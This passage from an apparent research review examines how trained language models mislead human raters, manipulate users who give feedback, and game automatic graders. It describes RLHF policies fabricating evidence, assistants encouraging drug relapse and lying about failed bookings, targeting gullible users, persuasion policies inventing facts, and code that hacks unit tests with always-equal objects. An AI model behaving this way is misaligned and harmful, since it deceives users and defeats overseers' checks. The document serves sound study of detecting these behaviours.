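| Stories, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The paper's abstract gives the rise in false positives as 24.1% on QuALITY (first row) and 18.3% on APPS (third row), but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases.

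The error rate helps rule out the possibility that the false positive rate rose only because raters had become more generous to every answer. About half of the story answers were right, so accepting right and wrong answers more often by the same amount would have added about as many mistakes on wrong answers as it removed on right ones. Instead, the error rate rose by 7 to 16 points, and with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

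Wen and colleagues also checked more ordinary explanations for the rise in false positives. They calculated false positives only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the rise can't come from comparing different questions. Raters used their full three minutes on the stories under both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors with the trained policy, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few easily misled people. The evidence is weakest for the programs, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

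### How the outputs misled people

The untrained policy also made up evidence, but often badly. Its quotations could be irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy argued consistently for a single answer and invented more convincing support. In one case it supplied statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

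The trained policy's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was clear enough for the rater to find the mistake. The trained policy had been trained against tests similar to the raters', though not the raters' own.

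As a control, the researchers trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the policies' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, and not just the extra training, mattered.

Other researchers had used a *probe*, which reads a network's internal activity, to detect deliberate deception. It spotted flawed code almost perfectly in a model trained to write such code on a secret cue, but a modified version did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy. Spot checks may not be enough either, since Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human and the same outputs can mislead them.

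### Could the policy have learned the right answer?

In 2026, ICLR's blog track published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination of the study by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They reproduced the falling accuracy and rising reward for the stories with the general reward model. But their trained policies favored a single letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original starting policy already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

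They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before it reached the policy. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't check an answer against the story.

With those inputs, the policy could learn to sound correct even though it could rarely learn to be correct. Chandna and colleagues argue that this makes the experiment more like the artificial setups it was meant to improve on, because developers of a real system would treat both problems as serious bugs.

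They then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. They had to use a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, because the full stories were too long for Llama 2. They also had the policy reason before answering and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

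In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain depended on having the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have removed the original decline, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A policy might write dense, harder-to-read code to fit that limit. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect on programmers, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

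### What the authors replied

In December 2025, Wen and colleagues defended the study in a reply published with the first posting of the re-examination. They said the flawed rewards were deliberate. Real raters don't have time to check a long text, they argued, so a reward model that isn't given the text simulates raters who can't verify what they read. They said they had never prompted the policy to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to do without this.

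The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Raters with little time do judge partly by plausibility, and Lang's theory is about such raters. But their lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the policy, which has to answer the question. Even for the reward model, withholding the story only roughly imitates the study's human raters, who had the story and three minutes to search it. The judges in the earlier debate research that the study cites also lacked the full text, but they had other help, such as opposing arguments.

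The original paper also described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't discuss the missing text. Its appendix lists the inputs to the reward model and the policy, and neither list includes the story. But the policy did receive part of the story, so a reader could not have worked out what each model saw.

The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues covered only one of the three settings and recruited no raters. Their policy became more accurate, but at 72% accuracy it is still wrong on more than a quarter of questions, and nobody has measured whether people accept those wrong answers more readily than before. The researchers argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in this way, which is plausible but doesn't replace that measurement.

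They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish the paid annotators in this study from ordinary users, whose feedback they say has already led models to mislead people in real products. The original result still supports a narrower claim than the one in its title, which is that its policies misled careful, motivated people more often after training. It doesn't show that RLHF has this effect when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

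### What a valid test needs

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence a study needs depends on its claim. Showing that a behaviour occurs takes less evidence than showing what caused it. A rise in false positives establishes the behaviour, but identifying its cause requires a separate comparison for each of the other possible causes.

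| Other explanation for the rise | Comparison that tests it | In the study by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve of everything more | Error rates on right and wrong outputs | Overall error rate rose |
| The two policies fail on different questions | Only questions that both got wrong | Done |
| Raters made less effort | Time spent and tests written | Effort was similar or greater |
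| The policy couldn't find the answer | Full information for the policy | Not done |
| The reward model couldn't recognise the answer | A reward model with the same evidence as raters | Only a perfect reward, for comparison |
| Raters would have been wrong anyway | Raters who see the question but no argument | Not reported |

The last comparison comes closest to a frozen source. Suppose 40% of people choose the wrong answer after three minutes with the passage alone, and 65% do when they also read the policy's argument. The argument then raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. If 65% choose the wrong answer either way, the errors come from the difficulty of the question. Comparing two versions of a policy shows whether training made the arguments more misleading, but not whether either version misled anybody compared with no argument.

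Varying the time limit would also help. If people with an hour reject the wrong answers that people with three minutes accept, the problem is lack of time, and developers can give raters more. If false positives stay high, the raters lack either the skill or the evidence to judge. Wen and colleagues kept the time fixed within each task and didn't compare raters of different ability.

The answers a study treats as correct need checking too. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a test of deception in language models whose makers reported 97.1% agreement with human judgements, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to say what was true. They also scored a fixed set of outputs from another kind of experiment, and the measured rate of bad behaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which AI judge they used and how they treated scores exactly at the cutoff. In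 their rater study, Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, and their payments for judging programs discouraged that answer, so a different scoring rule or pay scheme could change the false positive rate.

Satisfaction scores can't replace a comparison with the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of an assistant's responses got a perfect rating after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a marketplace test, the assistant also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured, including *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%. The rise in both ratings and misleading language is consistent with the idea that misleading language earns good ratings, but it doesn't show that any particular evaluator came to believe something false.

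### Whether raters have a stable judgement to mislead

Studies of this kind assume that raters start with settled judgements, which a policy's outputs then distort. Two recent papers give reasons to test this assumption first.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. This makes it risky to ask raters afterwards why they approved an output, as studies of misleading answers often do. It doesn't mean that the original choices were random, since a person can have a reason for choosing a text and still not remember which one she chose.

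Wu also deliberately corrupted preference labels and trained reward models on them. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, but the models' accuracy on pairs of answers, the usual measure of a reward model, hardly changed. Developers who watched only that measure could miss a large fault in their raters' choices. Replacing the raters with AI judges would not easily fix this, because some of the 15 models Wu tested noticed swaps mainly by matching text. When their earlier reasoning was no longer in view, these models missed more than half of the swaps, up from almost none.

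Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistency was systematic and had a directional bias. Removing purely random noise should have made the averages more precise without shifting them much in one direction.

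Researchers can't calculate a false positive rate for value judgements like these, because they have no agreed correct answer. They can still give raters some items twice, before and after training, to learn how often people contradict themselves when the output hasn't changed. On factual tasks, the repeated items also provide a baseline for the rise in errors. If raters reverse 15% of their verdicts on identical outputs, researchers need many more raters before they can conclude much from a difference of a few points between two policies.

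The best way to settle the dispute over Wen's study is probably to train a policy against a reward model, with both able to read the whole story, and then have blinded raters judge the policy's wrong answers alongside those of the untrained version. Chandna and colleagues have built the training setup, which takes about three days per run on eight high-end processors. The human evaluation in the original study took 150 hours.

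## Testing whether a system manipulates the people who give it feedback

A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's prompt, and the policy has no information about her. But a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has just told the assistant what she wants, and the assistant may also have notes on her from earlier conversations. If developers train on her clicks, the policy can get more reward by influencing her, and it can use this information to tailor its influence to her.

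### What counts as manipulation

No definition of manipulation by AI systems is generally accepted. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the existing definitions by which of four elements they require.

| Element | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing the person raise the system's score in training? | The system may never act on the incentive |
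| Intent | Does the behaviour come from something like planning towards an objective? | Nobody agrees on how to measure it |
| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | She could be unaware of many things, and it isn't clear which ones matter |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would have been without the influence? | Someone has to decide how she would have changed anyway |

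Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reply that a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is going on. They would keep covertness as a rough indicator of manipulation but not as part of the definition.

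It is hard to define manipulation without including harm. If all intentional influence counted, as some researchers have proposed, the definition would cover a program that orders maths exercises, which is supposed to change what students believe. Manipulation doesn't require false statements. Someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by telling him about real recent crashes.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

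The argument for requiring intent is that accidents shouldn't count as manipulation. During training, a policy tries outputs more or less at random, and one of them might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. If the policy never repeats it, "manipulation" seems too strong a word. Franklin and colleagues also value intent because it separates incidental cases from the "purposeful" techniques that the European Union's AI Act prohibits.

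The main argument against requiring intent is that it can't yet be measured. Carroll and colleagues review several definitions, including one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better by its own standards. This can't be checked directly in a language model, which has no readable list of expected outcomes. The requirement is disputed even for people. Baron argues that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it.

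*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could get around this problem by treating the designer's intention to manipulate as the system's, or by making foreseeable harm enough, as it is in negligence. The paper acknowledges that this gets complicated when a deep learning system acts independently of its designer. In financial law, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

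A more practical test is whether the system's behaviour adapts when its effects change. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose developers alter a simulated user so that flattery stops working and guilt starts working. If the policy switches from flattery to guilt under further training, it is tracking its influence on the user. A policy that had influenced the user only by accident would not make that switch.

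Evaluators don't seem to need to know whether a system intends to mislead users in order to decide whether a feedback signal is safe to train on, because the score rises and the user is misled either way. To avoid counting accidents, they can require that the behaviour recur regularly across repeated tests. Intent matters more for assigning blame, and perhaps for predicting what a system will do in untested situations.

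### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user ratings changes an assistant when harmful answers can earn high ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and built four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What training produced |
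|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as relapse into drug use | Encouragement, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the assistant sees the error | False confirmations, or attempts to put the user off |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | Answers that leave out the risks |
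| Political questions | Asks about politics in a way that reveals an opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across 28 variants of these settings, so the policy never saw the same one twice. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Training then went in rounds:

1. The current policy holds a large number of conversations with simulated users.
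2. The best-rated sixteenth of them count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. An algorithm called *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely.
4. The new policy starts the next round.

KTO suits this kind of data because it doesn't need feedback on two answers to the same prompt, which companies seldom get from users. The researchers rated replies on a scale and converted the highest and lowest ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down, because the simulated users were very bad at giving sparse feedback directly.

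The starting policy almost always behaved acceptably, with some exceptions in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. When a chef with a history of overdose asked whether to take a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit, the trained policy called it a great idea. When a transplant patient was unsure whether to skip a dose of his anti-rejection drug, the policy suggested he give himself a break. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

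Some of these behaviors carried over to settings the policy hadn't trained in. After training on action advice alone, it consistently lied about failed bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people presumably would not reward an assistant for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who rewarded sound advice. In its notes, the assistant described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

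Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to treat them differently. In one pair of test conversations, the user was Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The policy offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as receptive to feedback about it, but told him to yell more often and with more passion when the notes indicated that he believed the chatbot was infallible.

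The average ratings show why this is hard to notice:

| Policy | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The policy in the last row raised satisfaction in both groups. Weighted by group size, average satisfaction rose by about 0.4 points, and nearly nine-tenths of that came from the ordinary users, who got better answers. Developers watching the average would have seen a modest, healthy-looking improvement.

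The same figures give a rough idea of when targeting is worthwhile. The harmful style gained about 4.3 points with a gameable user and lost about 5.4 with anybody else. A policy that couldn't distinguish between them would therefore gain on average only if more than 55% of users were gameable. When only 2% are, the policy needs strong evidence about the individual user. A cue has to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the probability from 2% to 55%. Notes that describe a user as gullible easily meet that threshold, but a single ambiguous message may not.

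Follow-up experiments were consistent with this. When the notes were removed and the two groups' messages differed only subtly, the policy struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did better after two. If users opened with identical messages, it could still distinguish them by waiting for their second message, though it often got them wrong. In the hardest conditions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

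The cue that identifies gameable users doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful at first. In all of these follow-ups, half the users were gameable, so the results don't show that a favourite colour would be enough if only 2% were.

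### Why the standard evaluations missed it

Williams and colleagues evaluated the trained policies on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In the first sycophancy test, a user's suggestions shifted the original model's accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. After training with 2% gameable users, the shift was 13 points, and the toxicity score had fallen from 0.12 to 0.10. Even when every user was gameable, the shift reached only 21 points and the toxicity score only 0.18, and results on the other sycophancy test didn't change.

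These tests consist of quiz questions, requests for feedback and unfinished sentences. None of them contains the notes that set off the harmful behaviour, so the policy answered much as it had before. This resembles the subgroup problem in image classifiers, except that here the subgroup is the kind of person who sets off the harmful behaviour, and the benchmark includes no one of that kind.

### Two mitigations that partly backfired

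The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. But they lowered the policy's sycophancy shift to 6 points and its toxicity score to 0.04, both better than before any training on user feedback. A developer relying on these benchmarks would therefore have chosen this policy over the original model, despite its harmful behaviour.

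The second method used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the policy replied that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first, without mentioning the error.

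The filter failed in a different way on therapy talk and political questions. It removed most of the bad conversations, and those that remained were much milder than what the policy normally produced. But training on these borderline cases was still enough to make the policy consistently produce plainly harmful answers.

### How much of this is manipulation

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than "feedback tampering", because they see the policy as exploiting a flaw in what users reward more than changing what users want. The frozen-source test gives different results across their four settings.

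In therapy talk and political questions, the user already wants approval, and her rating would stay the same under the test. This is therefore sycophancy, though far more dangerous than praising a poor essay. Booking assistance is manipulation because the rating depends on a false belief that the policy created, and it would drop sharply if the user could see the error message. Action advice is also manipulation, since the user was undecided, the answer persuaded her to act, and the good experience that followed raised her later ratings.

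The experiment with 2% of users covered only therapy talk, so the strongest evidence of targeting is about *sycophancy* aimed at vulnerable people. In booking assistance, the system had nobody to single out because no user could see the tool's errors.

The study's evidence that the policy manipulates users intentionally is only suggestive. The researchers gave a policy trained with 10% gameable users a private scratchpad to reason in before answering. For one gameable user, its reasoning included a plan to leave out the negative consequences of methamphetamine and make quitting sound like a bad idea. When the same user had different character notes, the plan was to remind him of the consequences of a relapse. In nearly every case, the scratchpad reasoning justified the harm as being for the user's own good, which the researchers call *RL-induced motivated reasoning*. But written reasoning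 may not reflect the process that produces an answer, and the researchers had to use what they describe as a very extreme prompt to get reasons of any depth.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

Some features of these settings make harmful behaviour easier to learn than it would be in practice. The booking tool always fails, and harmful actions always have pleasant short-term results. The ratings come from a language model that researchers instructed to react in particular ways. Williams and colleagues accept this and claim only that such behaviour *can* emerge from plausible feedback. Measuring how often it does would require testing on real users, which they considered costly and possibly unethical.

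I put the most weight on the 2% result because it depends on few of the simulation's assumptions. It requires only that a few people reward harmful answers and that something in the conversation identifies them. Their share of the feedback also matters more than their share of the users. If gameable users click five times as often as everyone else, 2% of the population supplies 9% of the clicks.

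Real people can be steered without objecting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This shows that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect manipulation. Researchers gave the model its hidden objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on feedback would produce one.

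Few tests for manipulation have used long conversations. Several researchers expect manipulation to be worst when a policy optimises over many turns, as the recommender simulations would suggest. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour was not much more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to their algorithm, which seems fair, but the prediction is still unconfirmed.

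### Rewarding a change of mind directly

Later work examines another condition, how hard the listener is to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained policies to argue for the prosecution in 1,121 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and tested them on another 100. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an auditor could check whether the policy had made something up. The policy had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model that reported its belief in conviction after each turn.

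Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was simply the change in that belief:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability of convicting at the start and $\mu_3$ the probability after the third turn. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller policy (4 billion parameters) moved the stubborn juror by 86 percentage points, up from 49, so the juror ended at 96% on average instead of 59%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against a stubborn juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of games for a policy trained against a neutral juror. The policy also pressured the juror more often, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Both policies also fabricated more in two settings they had never trained in, selling a house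 and giving nutrition advice.

Freezing the source can't separate honest from dishonest persuasion here, because all of this reward comes from changing the juror's mind, and the reward doesn't measure whether the evidence changed it. Wei and colleagues compared 42 strategies across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the policy. Misrepresentation, coercive language and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift, but so was logical argument. These correlations don't show that the strategies caused the shifts. A more direct check would be to delete the invented claims from a speech and have a new juror read the rest.

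### Fabrications the model did not recognise

A policy that fabricates claims may or may not be able to tell that they have no support. To find out, the researchers took invented claims from three stages of training and asked the policy whether each was a true fact about the case. One claim, about a killing in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported a phantom that night. The researchers sometimes asked the question out of context and sometimes replayed the trial and had the judge interrupt to ask it.

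Fabrications from later in training were easier for every version of the policy to identify as false. But later versions were worse than earlier ones at identifying the same claims, and all versions made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it. The fabrication looks like a mix of deception and ordinary error.

This bears on the dispute about intent. If a system must know that its claims are false for them to be manipulation, some of this behaviour doesn't count, although it misleads the juror just as much. The policy's failure to recognise fabrications doesn't seem to cause the behaviour. When the researchers also trained it to spot them, it did so almost perfectly, but it used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as before.

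Warning the policy about forbidden strategies, or first training it on clean examples, helped initially, but the effect faded as reinforcement learning continued. The policy sometimes noted in its written reasoning which strategies were prohibited but used them anyway. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better, reducing their number by 55 to 57%, but persuasiveness rose much less, by 26 to 27%. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results, with misaligned strategies falling by 60 to 72% and persuasiveness rising by 31 to 49%.

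The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as juror, auditor and the judge that applied the penalty, so a policy could partly be learning what this model fails to detect. The policies were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments, and no humans served as jurors.

Biased users may affect a model's behavior beyond their own conversations with it. Wei and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which interaction with biased users led to broader dishonesty in a model.

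### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI described in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the model praised and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI, the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

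In the second account, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to user feedback. The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also said that the assistant's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

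The warning signs resembled those in the simulations. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the evaluation and trial results were good.

Most of what OpenAI describes is sycophancy. Flattering users, agreeing with them and validating their anger all fit what they already think or feel. Urging someone to act impulsively is closer to manipulation, as in the action-advice setting, but we can't tell from a harmful answer alone why it got its score. To show manipulation, OpenAI would have needed to find that users rated answers highly *because* the model had changed their minds. It could have tested this by showing the same answers to similar people who hadn't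 been through the conversation, or by asking users to rate the advice again a week later, once they knew how it had turned out. Neither account reports such a comparison.

The accounts also don't show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation is only what it believes happened. Retraining the same update without the new reward would have isolated that reward's effect.

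### Detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable people

An outside auditor usually sees only conversations and can't retrain the system. Jiang and colleagues asked whether conversations alone are enough to detect an assistant exploiting a customer's weakness. Their assistants had hidden instructions from a company telling them what to sell, and had not learned to exploit customers from feedback. Their replies may still resemble those of a policy that learned to target people, and the same measurement method applies to both.

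The researchers first recorded which option a model recommended, without a sales goal, in each of 540 everyday decisions between two options. They then made the other option the goal, so any shift towards it had to come from the instructions. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline's instructions favoured the voucher, the model cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

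The measure of targeting subtracts twice. If $e$ is the share of replies that use the disclosed situation as leverage, then

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{no goal}})_{\text{vulnerable}} - (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{no goal}})_{\text{control}}$$

The first subtraction removes what the model does without a goal, and the second removes pressure it applies to everybody. Among nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 for anxious customers and −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject. Twelve of the 15 models tested used distress or financial strain in this way. The behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed the company's option and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than their control.

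The researchers next trained small text classifiers to distinguish sales pushes that exploit a customer's disclosure from ordinary salesmanship. The best classifier was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General language models were right at most 62% of the time on the same replies. This should worry developers who use such models to filter their training data, as in the experiments on user feedback.

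The classifiers were least accurate in the cases that mattered most. On replies from the open models to vulnerable customers, they missed 15 to 29% of the exploitative pushes, compared with 8 to 16% for the controls. This may be because kind and exploitative replies both mention the customer's trouble. The AUC also fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on a type of vulnerability that was absent from training. When the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, a detector trained on open selling could barely detect whether a push came from the company (0.53 to 0.61), although it could still recognise exploitation.

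Counting manipulative replies doesn't measure their effect. In a study of 10,101 participants by Akbulut and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well its manipulation worked.

### Sampling by type of user

Suppose an assistant harms only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, and harms them in every conversation. An auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, chance of missing the problem. She would have to read 149 to bring that chance below 5%. If the assistant harms those users in only one conversation in ten, she has a 90% chance of missing the problem after reading 50 conversations, and would have to read about 1,500 to bring it below 5%.

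A tester looking for manipulation of vulnerable users does much better by screening for those users, even crudely, than by reading conversations at random. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and the screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, about 14% of the flagged users will be vulnerable, which is seven times their share of the population.

| 50 conversations drawn from | Chance of missing harm in every vulnerable conversation | Chance of missing harm in one in ten |
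|---|---|---|
| All users | 36% | 90% |
| Users flagged by the screen | 0.05% | 49% |
| Known vulnerable users | 0% | 0.5% |

Developers should group users by information available to the policy, since it can target only what it can detect. Obvious starting points are disclosed distress, money trouble, isolation, dependence on the assistant, and stored notes about a user's character. These groupings would not have identified people who like red. To cover such arbitrary cues, developers can group users by their past ratings and read more conversations with those who gave a thumbs up to answers that an independent reviewer considers harmful.

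Each group needs its own result, because an average over all users would dilute the harm again. Even if none of 50 sampled conversations with a group is harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations in that group could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Developers should draw these samples from the conversations they train on, where any cue the policy has learned will be present. Outsiders seldom have access to those conversations, but they can invent pairs of users who, like the two Mateos, differ in one trait and send the same message, and then compare the replies.

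## Testing whether a system targets its automatic grader

A policy in training produces far more outputs than people can mark, so developers use automatic graders for much of the marking. A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A scoring program compares an answer with a key, or checks whether an agent has finished its task. For work that no program can check, developers use a *judging model*, a language model that marks an output against written criteria. Each grader replaces a person's judgment of whether the work is good, but checks only part of what makes it good.

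Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the only test uses the list 3, 1, 2. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. The policy that wrote it has matched a weak test through a proxy. A program could also pass by changing the test file so that every answer counts as correct, which is manipulation because it changes what the source records.

| What the program does | Visible tests | Hidden tests, run separately | Visible tests, run where the program can't alter them |
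|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts any list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always returns 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Changes the test file | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The last column is the frozen-source test.

A policy may also seek out the grader to learn what it accepts, for example by searching for stored answers. Copying an answer key isn't manipulation by itself, because it leaves the grader unchanged. The copied answer would give the same results as the second row of the table, so developers can distinguish the two cases only by reading the record of what the policy did.

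### Comparing the visible score with a hidden one

The basic check compares the training score with a score from hidden tests or expert review that was never used in training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* while training the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes. A complete test program gave the true score.

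The visible pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the hidden pass rate peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. Developers who watched only the visible pass rate would have missed this drop.

A gap like this doesn't show how the policy got its score. Beigi and colleagues count an output as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the visible tests and less than 0.1 on the hidden ones. By the end, about 65% of outputs met that definition. A program written to solve the task but containing a serious mistake could also meet it if the visible tests were weak enough. Before hacks became predominant, programs that passed the visible tests but only some of the hidden ones also became more common, which looks more like ordinary overfitting.

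One of the loopholes is hard to classify. The policy learned to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The unchanged test file suggests matching, but the loophole is closer to altering the grader because the comparison used the submission's own rule for equality. The submission would no longer pass if the grader compared plain values by its own rule.

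Hidden tests can fail in the same way as visible ones if they run where the submitted program can alter them. And if developers repeatedly use hidden-test scores to choose between versions of a policy, those scores become part of the selection process, like the outer layer of training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Expert review is the alternative for work without clear tests. A second judging model is a poor substitute for an expert if it shares the first one's biases.

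### One model, three very different measurements

Exploiting a grader also distorts measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

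| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

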